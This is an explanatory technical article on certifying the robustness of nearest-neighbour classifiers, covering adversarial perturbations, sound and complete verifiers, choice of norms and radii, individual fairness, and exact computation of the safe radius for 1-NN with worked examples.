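# Certified robustness of nearest-neighbour classifiers and its use in safety arguments

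## Nearest-neighbour classifiers and why a label needs a guarantee

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new input by finding the stored, labelled examples closest to it and choosing the most common label among them. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed the method in 1951, and Thomas Cover later extended it. A robustness certificate for such a classifier is a mathematical proof that its label for a given input cannot change while the input, or the stored data, changes within stated limits. Developers can offer such proofs as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The value of this evidence depends on exactly what the proof covers.

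### The rule

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN) uses a set of stored examples, a way of measuring distance and a whole number k. Each example is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, together with a label. The list represents a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The classifier computes an input's distance to every stored point, keeps the k nearest and counts their labels. With k = 1 (written 1-NN), the input takes the label of its nearest neighbour.

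The usual distance is Euclidean, or straight-line, distance. Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences along each coordinate, is a common alternative, and the two can give different nearest neighbours. From the origin, the point (2, 2) is nearer than (3, 0) by Euclidean distance (2.83 against 3) but farther by Manhattan distance (4 against 3). A proof about a classifier that uses one distance therefore does not apply to a classifier that uses the other, even on the same data.

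A nearest-neighbour classifier needs a rule for ties. Votes tie when k = 2 and the neighbours disagree, or when k = 3 and each neighbour has a different label. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017), the labels are 0 and 1, and the classifier outputs 1 whenever the neighbours' labels add up to at least k/2, so an even split goes to class 1. Another convention returns every label that shares the top count. An odd k prevents split votes between two classes, but distances can still tie. *Nearest Neighbors*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, warns that if neighbours k and k + 1 are equally distant and have different labels, the result depends on the order of the training data. Two installations holding the same examples in a different order could therefore disagree about the same input. This hardly matters in everyday use, but anyone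 writing a proof about every point of a region has to settle the tie rule first, because the region may contain tied points.

### Where people use k-NN

*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2021) lists data mining, recommendation and anomaly detection among the uses of k-NN, in systems whose builders prefer a simple, interpretable model. *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025) adds high-assurance settings, where developers must justify a system's behaviour to a demanding standard.

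Nearest-neighbour classifiers are attractive partly because every decision can be traced to particular stored examples. If an inspector asks why an input received its label, the engineer can show the k neighbours that voted. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, describe this as interpretability from a "data perspective", but argue that such explanations can be impractical when each example has hundreds or thousands of features. That seems right for laboratory readings, where five neighbours might mean several thousand numbers to read, but less of a worry for photographs, which a person can compare at a glance.

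The other attraction of k-NN is that it needs almost no training. Someone has to choose k, usually by trying several values on held-out data, but there is no long optimisation run like the one that sets a neural network's millions of individually meaningless parameters. The stored examples are the model, so a correction to one of them takes effect at the next prediction. This also means that anyone who can alter the stored data can alter the classifier.

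An engineer can trace how the classifier reached a decision and still not be able to depend on the label, because the trace does not show whether a slightly different input would have received the opposite one.

### Four points and a flipped label

A classifier with four stored examples is enough to show the problem. Two examples are of class A, at (0, 1) and (0, −1.2), and two are of class B, at (2, 0) and (3, 0). Distance is Euclidean. The input is z = (0, 0), and the last column of the table gives the distances after z has moved 0.8 to the right.

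| Stored example | Class | Distance from z = (0, 0) | Distance from (0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | A | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| (0, −1.2) | A | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| (2, 0) | B | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| (3, 0) | B | 3.00 | 2.20 |

The nearest example to z is (0, 1), so the 1-NN label is A. The three nearest examples are both A examples and (2, 0), so the 3-NN label is also A, by two votes to one. After the move to (0.8, 0), the nearest example is (2, 0), so the 1-NN label changes to B. The 3-NN label stays A because the three nearest examples are the same.

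The decision boundary is the line or surface where the label changes. For 1-NN, class B occupies a wedge that opens to the right, with its tip at (0.7, −0.1). Its upper edge runs along the line 4x − 2y = 3, whose points are equally far from (0, 1) and (2, 0). Its lower edge runs along 4x + 2.4y = 2.56, whose points are equally far from (0, −1.2) and (2, 0). Both edges steepen at x = 2.5, because beyond that (3, 0) replaces (2, 0) as the nearest B example. The rest of the plane is labelled A.

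With four stored examples, 3-NN leaves out only the farthest one, so the label is always the opposite of that example's class. Class A now occupies a wedge that opens to the left, with its tip at (1.3, −0.1) and its edges along 6x + 2.4y = 7.56 above and 6x − 2y = 8 below. The point (0, 3.2) lies directly above both A examples, and its nearest neighbour by a wide margin is the A example at (0, 1). Yet 3-NN labels it B, because the other A example, (0, −1.2), is 4.40 away and loses its vote to (3, 0), which is 4.39 away. The extra neighbours protect z against the move to (0.8, 0), but they do not protect every input.

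### What a failed attack leaves open

The size of the smallest change that flips the label is the minimum adversarial perturbation, written ε*. For a classifier f and an input z it is the smallest length of a change δ such that f(z + δ) differs from f(z). For 1-NN in the example, ε* is the distance from z to the tip of the B wedge, √0.5 or about 0.707. (At the tip itself two A examples and one B example are equally distant, so the label there depends on the tie rule. Any step from the tip into the wedge gives B.)

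An attack is a search for an input that changes the label. The obvious attack here is to move from z straight towards the nearest B example. It succeeds after a distance of 0.75, so ε* is at most 0.75. Suppose the attacker can move the input by no more than 0.72. The same attack then stops at (0.72, 0), where the label is still A, so it fails. A developer would be wrong to take this failure as reassurance, because the point (0.71, −0.1), which is not on the attack's path, is only 0.717 from z and has label B.

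Researchers have made the same mistake. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) quote an earlier claim that the smallest label-changing perturbation for 1-NN must lie on a straight line from the input to some example of another class. They show that the claim is false. Depending on how the points are arranged, the smallest label-changing perturbation along such lines can be arbitrarily many times larger than the smallest one overall.

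Errors of this kind also occur on real data. Wang and colleagues took 100 correctly classified images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and computed the exact ε* of each for a 1-NN classifier. The mean was 1.491. Their best attack matched that figure, but an attack that moves each image towards the average image of another class needed a mean change of 4.561. Someone using only the weaker attack would have overestimated the classifier's robustness by a factor of about three. For larger k, Sitawarin and colleagues later built an attack that found label changes up to 25 per cent closer, on average, than the next-best method did. Inputs that the older methods had failed to flip at a given distance might therefore still be flippable at that distance.

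Safety arguments need a lower bound on ε*. This comes from a verifier, a procedure that tries to prove that no label change exists within a given distance of the input. A crude verifier for the example needs only the triangle inequality, by which moving the input a distance r changes its distance to any stored point by at most r. The nearest A example starts at distance 1 from z, so after the move it is at most 1 + r away. The nearest B example starts at distance 2, so after the move every B example is at least 2 − r away. The nearest example therefore belongs to class A as long as 1 + r is smaller than 2 − r, which holds for every r below 0.5. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no search could check one by one. The proven distance is called a certified radius.

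For z, the verifier gives 0.5, the straight-line attack gives 0.75, and the true value of 0.707 lies between them. On the MNIST images, a sharper verifier by Wang and colleagues certified a mean radius of 1.370, against the exact 1.491. Better attacks and verifiers narrow the gap. A weak attack makes the classifier look safer than it is, whereas a weak verifier makes it look less safe, so the guarantee is less useful but still holds.

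### Stable, robust, sound, complete

An input's perturbation set contains all the changed versions of the input that a guarantee is meant to cover. For z this might be the disc of radius 0.5 around the origin. A classifier is *stable* on an input if it gives the same label to every point in the perturbation set. It is *robust* if it is stable and the label is correct. A certificate is a proof of stability for a stated classifier, input and perturbation set.

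A label can easily be stable without being robust. Suppose the input (0, 2) in the four-point example truly belongs to class B. Its nearest neighbour is the A example at distance 1, while the nearest B example is 2.83 away, so 1-NN wrongly labels it A and gives the same label throughout a disc of radius 0.5. Similarly, a medical classifier could return a provably stable "benign" for a malignant scan that lies among stored benign examples. Proving robustness requires knowing the correct label, which is possible on a test set but usually impossible for a new input in service, where knowing the label would make the classifier unnecessary. A tool can therefore prove that the label of a new input is stable, but usually not that it is robust.

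The literature does not consistently distinguish robustness from stability. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on neural networks designed for certification, treats every classifier as robust at radius zero at every point, including those it misclassifies, so it uses "robust" to mean stable. Wang and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by assuming that the classifier labels the input correctly, which makes stability and robustness equivalent.

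A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies an input whose label can change, and *complete* if it certifies every input whose label cannot change. The triangle-inequality argument is sound but incomplete. For example, it cannot certify a disc of radius 0.6 around z, although the label is constant there. Its failure to certify is therefore not evidence that the label can change. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that never certifies anything is sound.

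Completeness alone is also easy to achieve, but it is more dangerous. A developer could run an attack on each input and declare the input safe whenever the attack fails. This procedure is complete, because the attack always fails when no label change exists. It is also unsound, as the straight-line walk of length 0.72 showed. A safety argument needs a sound verifier, because a certificate from an unsound one implies nothing about the label. The verifier can be incomplete, although some good inputs will then go uncertified.

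Verification of this kind developed mainly around neural networks, where completeness takes a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units (simple components that replace negative numbers with zero), so nobody knows a fast general method for it. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that hard cases often remain unsolvable with a reasonable amount of computation. Nearest-neighbour classifiers received less attention. Wang and colleagues published the first verifier for them in 2019. Sitawarin and colleagues later described a search that finds the exact ε* for any k if it has unlimited time, and in 2025 Ranzato and colleagues published a sound and complete verifier for general k.

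## Deciding what the certificate should say

Before running a verifier, a developer has to decide which features of an input can change, how to measure the size of a change, how large a change to allow, and how the classifier itself measures distance. The verifier tries to prove whatever statement results, so poor choices can lead to a valid proof that the classifier has a useless or even undesirable property.

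### What can change, and how to measure it

Some features may stay fixed while others vary, and in the extreme case the others can take any value. Barceló and colleagues call the fixed features a *sufficient reason* for the label if their present values guarantee it regardless of the other features' values. In one of their examples, each input is three binary digits and every input whose third digit is 0 has a negative label, so the third digit alone is a sufficient reason for the label of (0, 0, 0). Real measurements rarely allow such a strong guarantee, so developers usually limit the size of the change instead.

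They do this with a norm, a rule that turns a change in several features into a single number. The table applies the three common norms to the four-point example, with the same 1-NN classifier and input z = (0, 0).

| Norm | Size of a change | Perturbation set in two dimensions | ε* for z | Nearest point where the label can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | Sum of the changes in each feature | Diamond | 0.750 | (0.75, 0) |
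| l2 | Straight-line length | Disc | 0.707 | (0.7, −0.1) |
| l∞ | Largest change in any one feature | Square | 0.700 | (0.7, −0.1) |

The choice of norm matters little in two dimensions, but it matters more as the number of features grows. If each of d features changes by r, the change has l∞ size r and l2 size r√d. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by r gives an l2 size of 28r. Wang and colleagues obtained a mean Euclidean certificate of radius 1.370, and a certificate of that radius guarantees the label only against l∞ changes of up to 0.049. Experiments on MNIST often allow l∞ changes of 0.1 or more.

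For binary features, the natural measure is the Hamming distance, the number of features that differ. Barceló and colleagues took a black-and-white image of a 4 and found that 13 was the smallest number of pixel changes that could make 1-NN classify it as a 9. The certificate for that image would cover changes to any 12 pixels.

A classifier that is robust under one norm may do badly under another. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, prove that no single decision boundary is best in every norm. In their example, where two classes lie on concentric spheres, the safest boundary against l2 changes is the sphere halfway between them. The safest boundary against l∞ changes dips towards the inner sphere at its poles, because an l∞ ball is a cube, and in high dimensions even a small cube resting on the pole has corners that reach the outer sphere. With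 radii 1 and 2 in 784 dimensions, their formula puts this boundary within 0.06 of the inner sphere at the poles in Euclidean distance, compared with 0.5 for the halfway sphere.

The norm used to measure the threat can differ from the distance used to select neighbours. All three rows of the table use Euclidean neighbours, as does the method of Wang and colleagues, which measures the change in l1, l2 or l∞. Changing the classifier's distance to match the threat would produce a different classifier and could make the problem harder. Barceló and colleagues show that when both distances are Euclidean, an algorithm can find a nearest label-changing input in polynomial time for any fixed odd k, but when both are Manhattan, deciding whether such an input exists within a given distance is NP-complete.

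### Units, categories and ties

Suppose a clinic uses 1-NN on systolic blood pressure (in mmHg) and blood glucose (in mmol/L) to decide which patients to refer to a specialist. A new patient has a pressure of 130 and a glucose of 6.0. Stored record P (136 and 6.2) has the label "no referral", and record Q (131 and 7.5) has the label "refer". Another laboratory reports the same glucose values in mg/dL, which multiplies them by 18.

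| | Glucose in mmol/L | Glucose in mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from patient to P | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| Distance from patient to Q | 1.80 | 27.02 |
| 1-NN label | Refer | No referral |
| ε* (Euclidean) | 3.17 | 14.23 |
| Change in glucose alone that ε* represents | 3.17 mmol/L | 0.79 mmol/L |

Changing the unit reverses the decision. It also makes the two radii impossible to compare. The radius of 14.23 covers a quarter of the glucose error that 3.17 covers, but more than four times the blood-pressure error, so the larger radius is not necessarily the stronger guarantee. A reader cannot interpret a radius without knowing the scale of every feature.

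The scikit-learn documentation gives a similar example with wine data, in which "proline" runs from 0 to 1,000 and "hue" only from 1 to 10. Without rescaling, proline largely determines which wines are neighbours, and the models fitted to scaled and unscaled data are completely different. Developers commonly rescale each feature by its spread, or by its range so that it runs from 0 to 1. Either way, the scaling constants come from the data. If blood pressure in the stored records runs from 90 to 190, a radius of 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale means 2 mmHg. If one record has 130 mistyped as 1,300, the range stretches and the same radius means about 24 mmHg. The certificate should therefore state the scaling constants, and the developer should freeze them.

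Categorical features need separate treatment. The usual encoding gives each category its own coordinate, set to 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others. Switching categories then moves the input a Euclidean distance of √2, so a ball of radius 0.1 around an input contains no switches. It does contain inputs with a value of 0.9 for "smoker", which describe no possible person. It makes more sense to list the permitted categories and certify the numerical features separately for each combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five features that can each vary over four categories give 1,024 combinations.

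Ties are also common when features are categorical or measurements are rounded. Barceló and colleagues use an "optimistic" rule, under which the label is positive if any valid choice of the k nearest examples has a positive majority. In the four-point example, a tie at the tip of the B wedge goes to whichever class counts as positive. The label is therefore stable on the whole disc of radius √0.5, including its edge, if A is positive, but only on smaller discs if B is positive. They restrict k to odd numbers because an even k can produce ties everywhere. With k = 2, positive examples at the odd whole numbers and negative examples at the even ones, every point on the line becomes positive, including the negative examples themselves. A developer can avoid relying on any tie rule by requiring the label to be the same however ties are broken. This reduces the certified radius very little, and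 the certificate stays valid if the stored data is reordered.

### Justifying the radius

The best source for a radius is usually a fact about how the data were produced. A value rounded to one decimal place can be wrong by up to 0.05. An instrument's specification may state a tolerance, and repeated readings of the same quantity show how much they vary. These errors can affect every feature at once, so a box with a separate limit for each feature is a suitable way to model them. An l∞ ball is a box whose limits are all equal after scaling.

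Scatter often has no hard limit. If errors follow a normal distribution, 99.7 per cent of the errors in one feature fall within three standard deviations. With ten features and independent errors, all ten fall within that range in only 97.3 per cent of records, so about one record in 37 lies outside the box and the certificate does not apply to it.

Cost or access limits what an attacker can change. If the attacker pays for each unit of change, the budget can be expressed as a limit on an l1 norm weighted by the price of changing each feature. If the attacker can falsify only a few entries, the limit should be on the number of features changed. The direction of the change matters too. If loan applicants can hide up to £500 of debt, a certificate for an application as received has to cover debts up to £500 higher than the reported figure, because the true value may lie there.

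*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two questions: how bad the result can get when the input changes by at most a fixed amount, and how large a change it takes to cause a given failure. The paper is about labelling every pixel of an image, but the distinction also applies to nearest-neighbour classifiers. When the tolerances are known, the first question seems better, since it can be stated in the application's units and answered yes or no. A developer who also wants a margin can ask by what factor every tolerance could grow before the label changes.

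### The ceiling set by the data

If two examples of different classes are less than 2r apart, their balls of radius r overlap. A point in the overlap can have only one label, so no classifier can be robust to radius r on both examples. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove a converse in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. If examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart, which they call *r-separated* data, some classifier is both accurate and stable to radius r.

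Their proof uses a classifier that gives each input the label of the closest class, where a class means every input that truly belongs to it. Move an example by less than r. Its own class is now less than r away, and every other class is still more than 2r − r = r away, so the label stays the same. (At exactly r the two distances can be equal, and the tie rule matters again.)

Yang and colleagues measured the separation of four image collections in l∞, with pixel values from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, SVHN contains images of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of a large photograph collection. The last column gives the ceiling, which is half of each collection's minimum distance.

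| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Minimum distance between classes in the training set | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

They first set aside a few images, including an SVHN image stored twice with different labels and another that was very noisy. The ceilings all exceed the usual attack radii, so these datasets give no reason to think that accuracy and stability conflict at those radii. However, the distances were measured on samples, and a larger sample could contain closer pairs.

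A 1-NN classifier reaches the ceiling at its stored examples if it selects neighbours with the same norm. Each stored example then keeps its label for any move shorter than half the distance to the nearest example of another class. A new input can change label after a smaller move. In the four-point example, the closest A and B examples are 2.24 apart, which gives a ceiling of 1.12, but the label of z can change at 0.707 because z lies some way from the stored examples of its own class. Separation does not make a robust classifier easy to learn, either. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies linear classifiers on separated data whose classes are not too spread out, and shows that the number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to the number of features, while the number needed for ordinary accuracy does not.

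### When the radius is too large

A larger certified radius is not always better, because the perturbation set can grow until it contains inputs that truly belong to another class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such inputs on MNIST. They altered test images within a fixed l∞ radius to turn one digit into another, by an automated method for 100 images and by hand for 50, and showed the results to 40 people. They counted an alteration as successful if at least 70 per cent of the people agreed on a new digit. The automated method succeeded for 21 per cent of the images at radius 0.3 and 37 per cent at radius 0.4. The hand-made alterations succeeded for 88 per cent at radius 0.4.

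They then tested a neural network with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at radius 0.4. It gave the automated alterations their original label 96 per cent of the time, but agreed with people on only 63 per cent of them. It agreed with people on 12 per cent of the hand-made alterations. The proof behind the 87 per cent is correct, but it shows only that the network's label stays the same throughout the ball. If people see different digits within the ball, the network must get at least one point wrong.

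The separation figures would not have prevented this. The MNIST ceiling of 0.369 rules out a radius of 0.4 but allows 0.3, at which the true label still changed for a fifth of the images. Half the distance between classes in a clean dataset is only an upper limit on the radius, because the dataset may lack the ambiguous images that lie between the classes. The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.031 (8 brightness levels out of 255) is less than a third of that dataset's ceiling, but even this may be too large for some images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimated from a small study with human judges that about 10 per cent of attacked images no longer fitted their original label.

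Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance under which every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because 1-NN with that distance and one labelled example of each class would never make a mistake. Since developers cannot expect to replace the norm with such a distance, they have to check the radius against the judgement of people who know the domain, ideally by showing them inputs from the edge of the perturbation set.

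### Individual fairness as stability

Individual fairness is the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) defines it as D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y), where d measures how different two people are for the task, M assigns each person a probability for every outcome, and D measures how different two such assignments are. A k-NN classifier gives each person a definite label, so D is 0 when two people receive the same label and can be set to 1 when they do not. The inequality then fails exactly when two people less than 1 apart receive different labels. Fairness towards a person x is therefore stability over the set of everyone less than 1 away from x, and a stability verifier can prove it without modification.

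When features vary continuously, the inequality cannot hold for every conceivable pair unless everyone gets the same label. Otherwise, some nearly identical people will fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary. *Fairness Through Awareness* avoids this by using random outcomes, whose probabilities can change gradually. With k-NN, a developer can instead certify fairness person by person.

The hard part is choosing d. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) notes this difficulty and gives the most common choice as a Mahalanobis-type distance, which accounts for the features' different scales. That solves the problem of units, but a feature's spread in the data does not determine whether a difference in it justifies different treatment. A simpler perturbation set varies only a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity. If ethnicity is not among the features,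 the certificate is trivial and proves very little, because other features such as zip codes can be highly correlated with it, as *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) points out. A more demanding set would contain the person's "counterfactual self", with every feature that ethnicity influences adjusted as well, but this requires a causal model of those influences.

### A specification for the clinic

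Suppose the clinic now uses 5-NN with Euclidean distance on five features. It divides age by 10 years, blood pressure by 20 mmHg and glucose by 1 mmol/L. It keeps these constants and the stored records fixed, and changes to the records need a separate certificate. The patient is 52, has a blood pressure of 130 mmHg and a glucose of 6.0 mmol/L, has public insurance, and says she does not smoke. The tolerances below are illustrative.

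| Feature | Values to cover | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 52 only | Taken from the date of birth |
| Systolic pressure | 124 to 136 mmHg | Two standard deviations of repeat readings |
| Glucose | 5.7 to 6.3 mmol/L | Laboratory tolerance of 5 per cent |
| Smoking | Yes or no | Patients may misreport it |
| Insurance | Public, private or none | Should not affect referral |

The two numerical tolerances both come to 0.3 after scaling, so the threat is an l∞ ball of radius 0.3 in pressure and glucose, which is a square. The classifier selects neighbours by Euclidean distance, but a Euclidean certificate of radius 0.3 would not be enough, because both readings can be wrong at once and the square's corners are 0.42 from its centre. There is one such square for each combination of the two smoking answers and three kinds of insurance, making six. The certificate should state that 5-NN returns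 the same label at every point of all six squares, however ties are broken. It would not cover a mix-up of two patients' blood samples, because that error cannot be described with a norm.

If the verifier cannot certify every square, it helps to know which ones failed. If only the three squares for smokers fail, a nurse can check the patient's answer about smoking. If the label differs between kinds of insurance, the clinic has found unequal treatment.

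The clinic should also ask whether the correct label is constant over the set. If its guideline calls for referral whenever glucose reaches 6.1, the correct decision changes within the interval 5.7–6.3, and a certificate of stability would prove that the classifier breaks the guideline for some of these readings. Narrowing the interval to 5.95–6.05 would make the correct label constant, but the laboratory's error would be as large as before, so this patient needs a second blood test.

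## Computing the exact safe radius for a single nearest neighbour

For a 1-NN classifier with Euclidean distance, a developer can compute ε* exactly. Wang and colleagues showed how to do this in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the numbers of examples and features. At about the same time, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, reached the same optimum by finding the optimal attack, which is the smallest change to an input that changes its predicted label. They credit parallel work by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, with also finding the optimal attack on 1-NN.

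### Voronoi cells

Every stored example has a Voronoi cell, the region of inputs nearer to it than to any other stored example. The cells fill the whole space, and 1-NN gives every input the label of the example whose cell it is in. To change the label, an attacker has to move the input into a cell of another class, so ε* is the shortest distance from the input to any such cell. In the four-point example, the B wedge consists of two cells. The wedge's closest point to z is its tip, which belongs to the cell of (2, 0).

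Computing the full diagram is practical only when there are few features. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell note that the Delaunay triangulation, a structure that links examples whose cells touch, can have on the order of n^(d/2) pieces for n examples with d features. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, with 784 pixels each, that is about 10^1873 pieces. The method uses only the walls of the cells and never lists their corners, where most of this complexity lies. Each wall lies halfway between the cell's own example and one other example, so a cell has at most n − 1 walls.

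### One quadratic program for each example of another class

With Euclidean distance the walls are flat. A point x is at least as near to example xj as to example xi when |x − xj|² ≤ |x − xi|². Both sides contain the term |x|² when expanded, and it cancels, which leaves a condition without squares of x. For x = z + δ the condition is

δ · (xj − xi) ≥ (|z − xj|² − |z − xi|²) / 2.

The right-hand side measures how much closer xi is than xj before the attack. To cancel that difference, the attacker's change δ has to move the input far enough in the direction from xi to xj.

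Take one example xj of another class. Wang and colleagues look for the smallest change that brings z at least as near to xj as to every example of z's own class:

minimise ½|δ|², subject to the condition above for every xi in the class of z.

This is a convex quadratic program, which minimises a squared length over a region with flat walls. Any local minimum of such a program is also a global minimum, and a polynomial-time algorithm for solving it has existed since 1980. The solver repeats the calculation for each xj of another class, and ε* is the length of the shortest δ it finds. The program omits the walls between xj and other examples outside the original class. This does not affect the final minimum, because a perturbation that reaches one of their cells also changes the label.

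For xj = (2, 0), the two A examples give the conditions 2δ₁ − δ₂ ≥ 1.5 and 2δ₁ + 1.2δ₂ ≥ 1.28. The shortest vector that meets both is (0.7, −0.1), with length 0.707. For xj = (3, 0), the shortest vector is (1.3, −0.1), with length 1.304. The smaller length, 0.707, is ε*.

The best attack leaves the straight line from z to its target because the attacker only has to get closer to the target than to any example of z's own class. On the straight line to (2, 0), the attacker becomes nearer to the target than to (0, −1.2) after a distance of 0.64, but does not become nearer to it than to (0, 1) until 0.75. Dipping slightly below the line takes the attacker further from (0, 1) and closer to (0, −1.2). This shortens the attack until the two A examples are equally far away, which happens at (0.7, −0.1).

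An attack that moves an input straight towards the nearest example of the other class can overestimate the safe radius by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose z is at the origin, with a single A example at (10, 0) and a single B example at (10, 1). Moving straight up reaches the boundary after 0.5. Moving towards the B example reaches it only after 5.02, ten times as far, and the ratio grows as the two examples move further to the right. Yang and colleagues measured the difference on nine two-class datasets, using the l∞ norm and 100 correctly classified inputs from each. The straight-line attack needed between 1.2 and 2.9 times the exact minimum distance. The two smallest ratios came from the two datasets with only two features, so two-dimensional diagrams probably make the attack look better than it is.

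For tree ensembles, which add up the votes of many decision trees, the same question is NP-hard, as it is for ReLU networks. All of these classifiers divide the space into flat-walled regions with a constant label or a simple formula in each, so the difference lies mainly in how many regions there are to search. A 1-NN classifier has one for each stored example. In a tree ensemble, Yang and colleagues point out, a region corresponds to a choice of one leaf from every tree, and a hundred trees with 32 leaves each allow up to 10^150 choices. Each unit of a ReLU network is either on or off, so the number of possible patterns can double with every unit added. (A k-NN classifier with k > 1 has a region for each possible set of k neighbours, and the exact method becomes expensive there too.)

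### Why any dual solution is a certificate

Any δ that satisfies the conditions is an attack. The proof that no shorter δ exists comes from combining the conditions.

We can multiply each condition by a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and add the results. Any δ that satisfies all the original conditions also satisfies this weighted sum. The sum is a single linear condition, so the points that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the distance from z to that boundary is easy to calculate. No attack on xj can be shorter than this distance. With equal weights on the two conditions for (2, 0), the sum is 4δ₁ + 0.2δ₂ ≥ 2.78, and every δ that satisfies it has length at least 2.78 / √16.04, or 0.694. Poorly chosen weights would give a smaller lower bound, but it would still be valid.

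The dual problem is the search for the best weights. Let A be the matrix whose rows are the vectors xj − xi, and let b be the list of the values (|z − xi|² − |z − xj|²) / 2, so that the attacker's conditions become Aδ + b ≥ 0. Wang and colleagues write the dual as

maximise −½|Aᵀλ|² − λ · b, subject to λ ≥ 0.

The dual value never exceeds the attacker's minimum. For any δ with Aδ + b ≥ 0 and any λ ≥ 0, λ · (Aδ + b) is not negative, so ½|δ|² is at least ½|δ|² − λ · (Aδ + b). Over all δ, that last expression is smallest at δ = Aᵀλ, where it equals the dual value D. Every attack on xj therefore has length at least √(2D).

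The two problems have the same value at the best weights. For (2, 0), these weights are 0.236 on the condition from (0, 1) and 0.114 on the condition from (0, −1.2). They give D = 0.25 and a radius of √0.5, which equals the length of the shortest attack.

An attack, however, needs only one δ for one xj, while a certificate needs weights for every xj of another class. This is because the certified radius is the smallest of the radii proved for these examples, and any example left out could be the one whose cell is closest.

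### A bound without a solver

Good weights need not come from an optimiser. If all the weight goes on a single condition, the best dual value has a closed form, and choosing the best xi for each xj gives

ε* ≥ min over j of max over i of (|z − xj|² − |z − xi|²) / (2|xj − xi|),

where j runs over the examples of other classes, i runs over the examples of z's own class, and any negative value counts as 0.

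The fraction is the distance from z to the wall between xi and xj. To make xj the nearest example, an attacker has to cross every wall between xj and the examples of z's class, including the furthest wall, hence the maximum. The attacker can choose whichever xj is easiest to reach, hence the minimum. A negative value means that z is already on xj's side of the wall, so the attacker doesn't have to cross it.

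| Target | Distance to wall with (0, 1) | Distance to wall with (0, −1.2) | Larger of the two | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.671 | 0.549 | 0.671 | 0.707 |
| (3, 0) | 1.265 | 1.170 | 1.265 | 1.304 |

The certified radius for z is 0.671. It is less than 0.707 because the formula treats each wall separately. The point nearest to z on the wall between (0, 1) and (2, 0) is (0.6, −0.3), which is 1.43 from both examples. The other A example is only 1.08 from that point, so the classifier still labels it A.

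Checking that point is useful in general. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that if no example of z's class is nearer to that point than the target is, the bound equals ε* and no quadratic program is necessary. Its classifiers apply the 1-NN rule to a small set of learned examples, called prototypes, so the same mathematics applies. Under the l2 norm, the check gave ε* without a quadratic program for 33 per cent of the correctly classified test images with 4,000 prototypes for MNIST, and for 73 per cent with 1,280 prototypes for CIFAR-10.

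The formula also improves on the triangle-inequality verifier, which gave z a radius of 0.5. If D is the distance from z to xj and d is the distance from z to xi, the numerator D² − d² equals (D − d)(D + d). The fraction is therefore the triangle-inequality radius, (D − d)/2, multiplied by (D + d)/|xj − xi|. That factor is never below 1, because going from xi to xj through z cannot be shorter than going directly. For z and the pair (0, 1) and (2, 0), it is 3/√5, or 1.34. It is much larger when the two examples are close to each other but far from the input. On their MNIST prototypes, Voráček and Hein found a mean radius of 0.39 with the triangle inequality and 1.86 with the closed-form bound.

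Taking into account that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 raised the mean bound further, to 1.96, against an exact mean of 1.99. Part of the ball around an image falls outside this range and contains no possible images, so a label change there does no harm. The larger radius covers only inputs within the range, so it would be wrong to quote it for a system that accepts other values.

If two stored examples with different labels coincide, the fraction becomes 0/0. A verifier can leave that pair out of the maximum, since dropping a condition can only lower the bound. The exact programs count a tie as a label change, which is safe because the radius is then valid for every shorter change to the input, however ties are broken. If ties go to z's own class instead, the label changes only strictly beyond a wall, and some target regions may be empty. Barceló and colleagues therefore first use a linear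 program to test whether the region is empty. If it is not, a ball contains a label change only when the minimum distance is strictly less than the ball's radius.

### Sorting, screening and greedy ascent

Although the computation takes polynomial time, solving the programs with a standard solver is still too slow. Wang and colleagues report that a commercial solver took 20 seconds for a single program with 6,000 stored examples, a tenth of MNIST. Each image needs one program for every example from another class, or about 5,400 programs, which would take about 30 hours. The full training set requires about 54,000 programs per image, and each is larger. Their algorithm avoids nearly all of this work.

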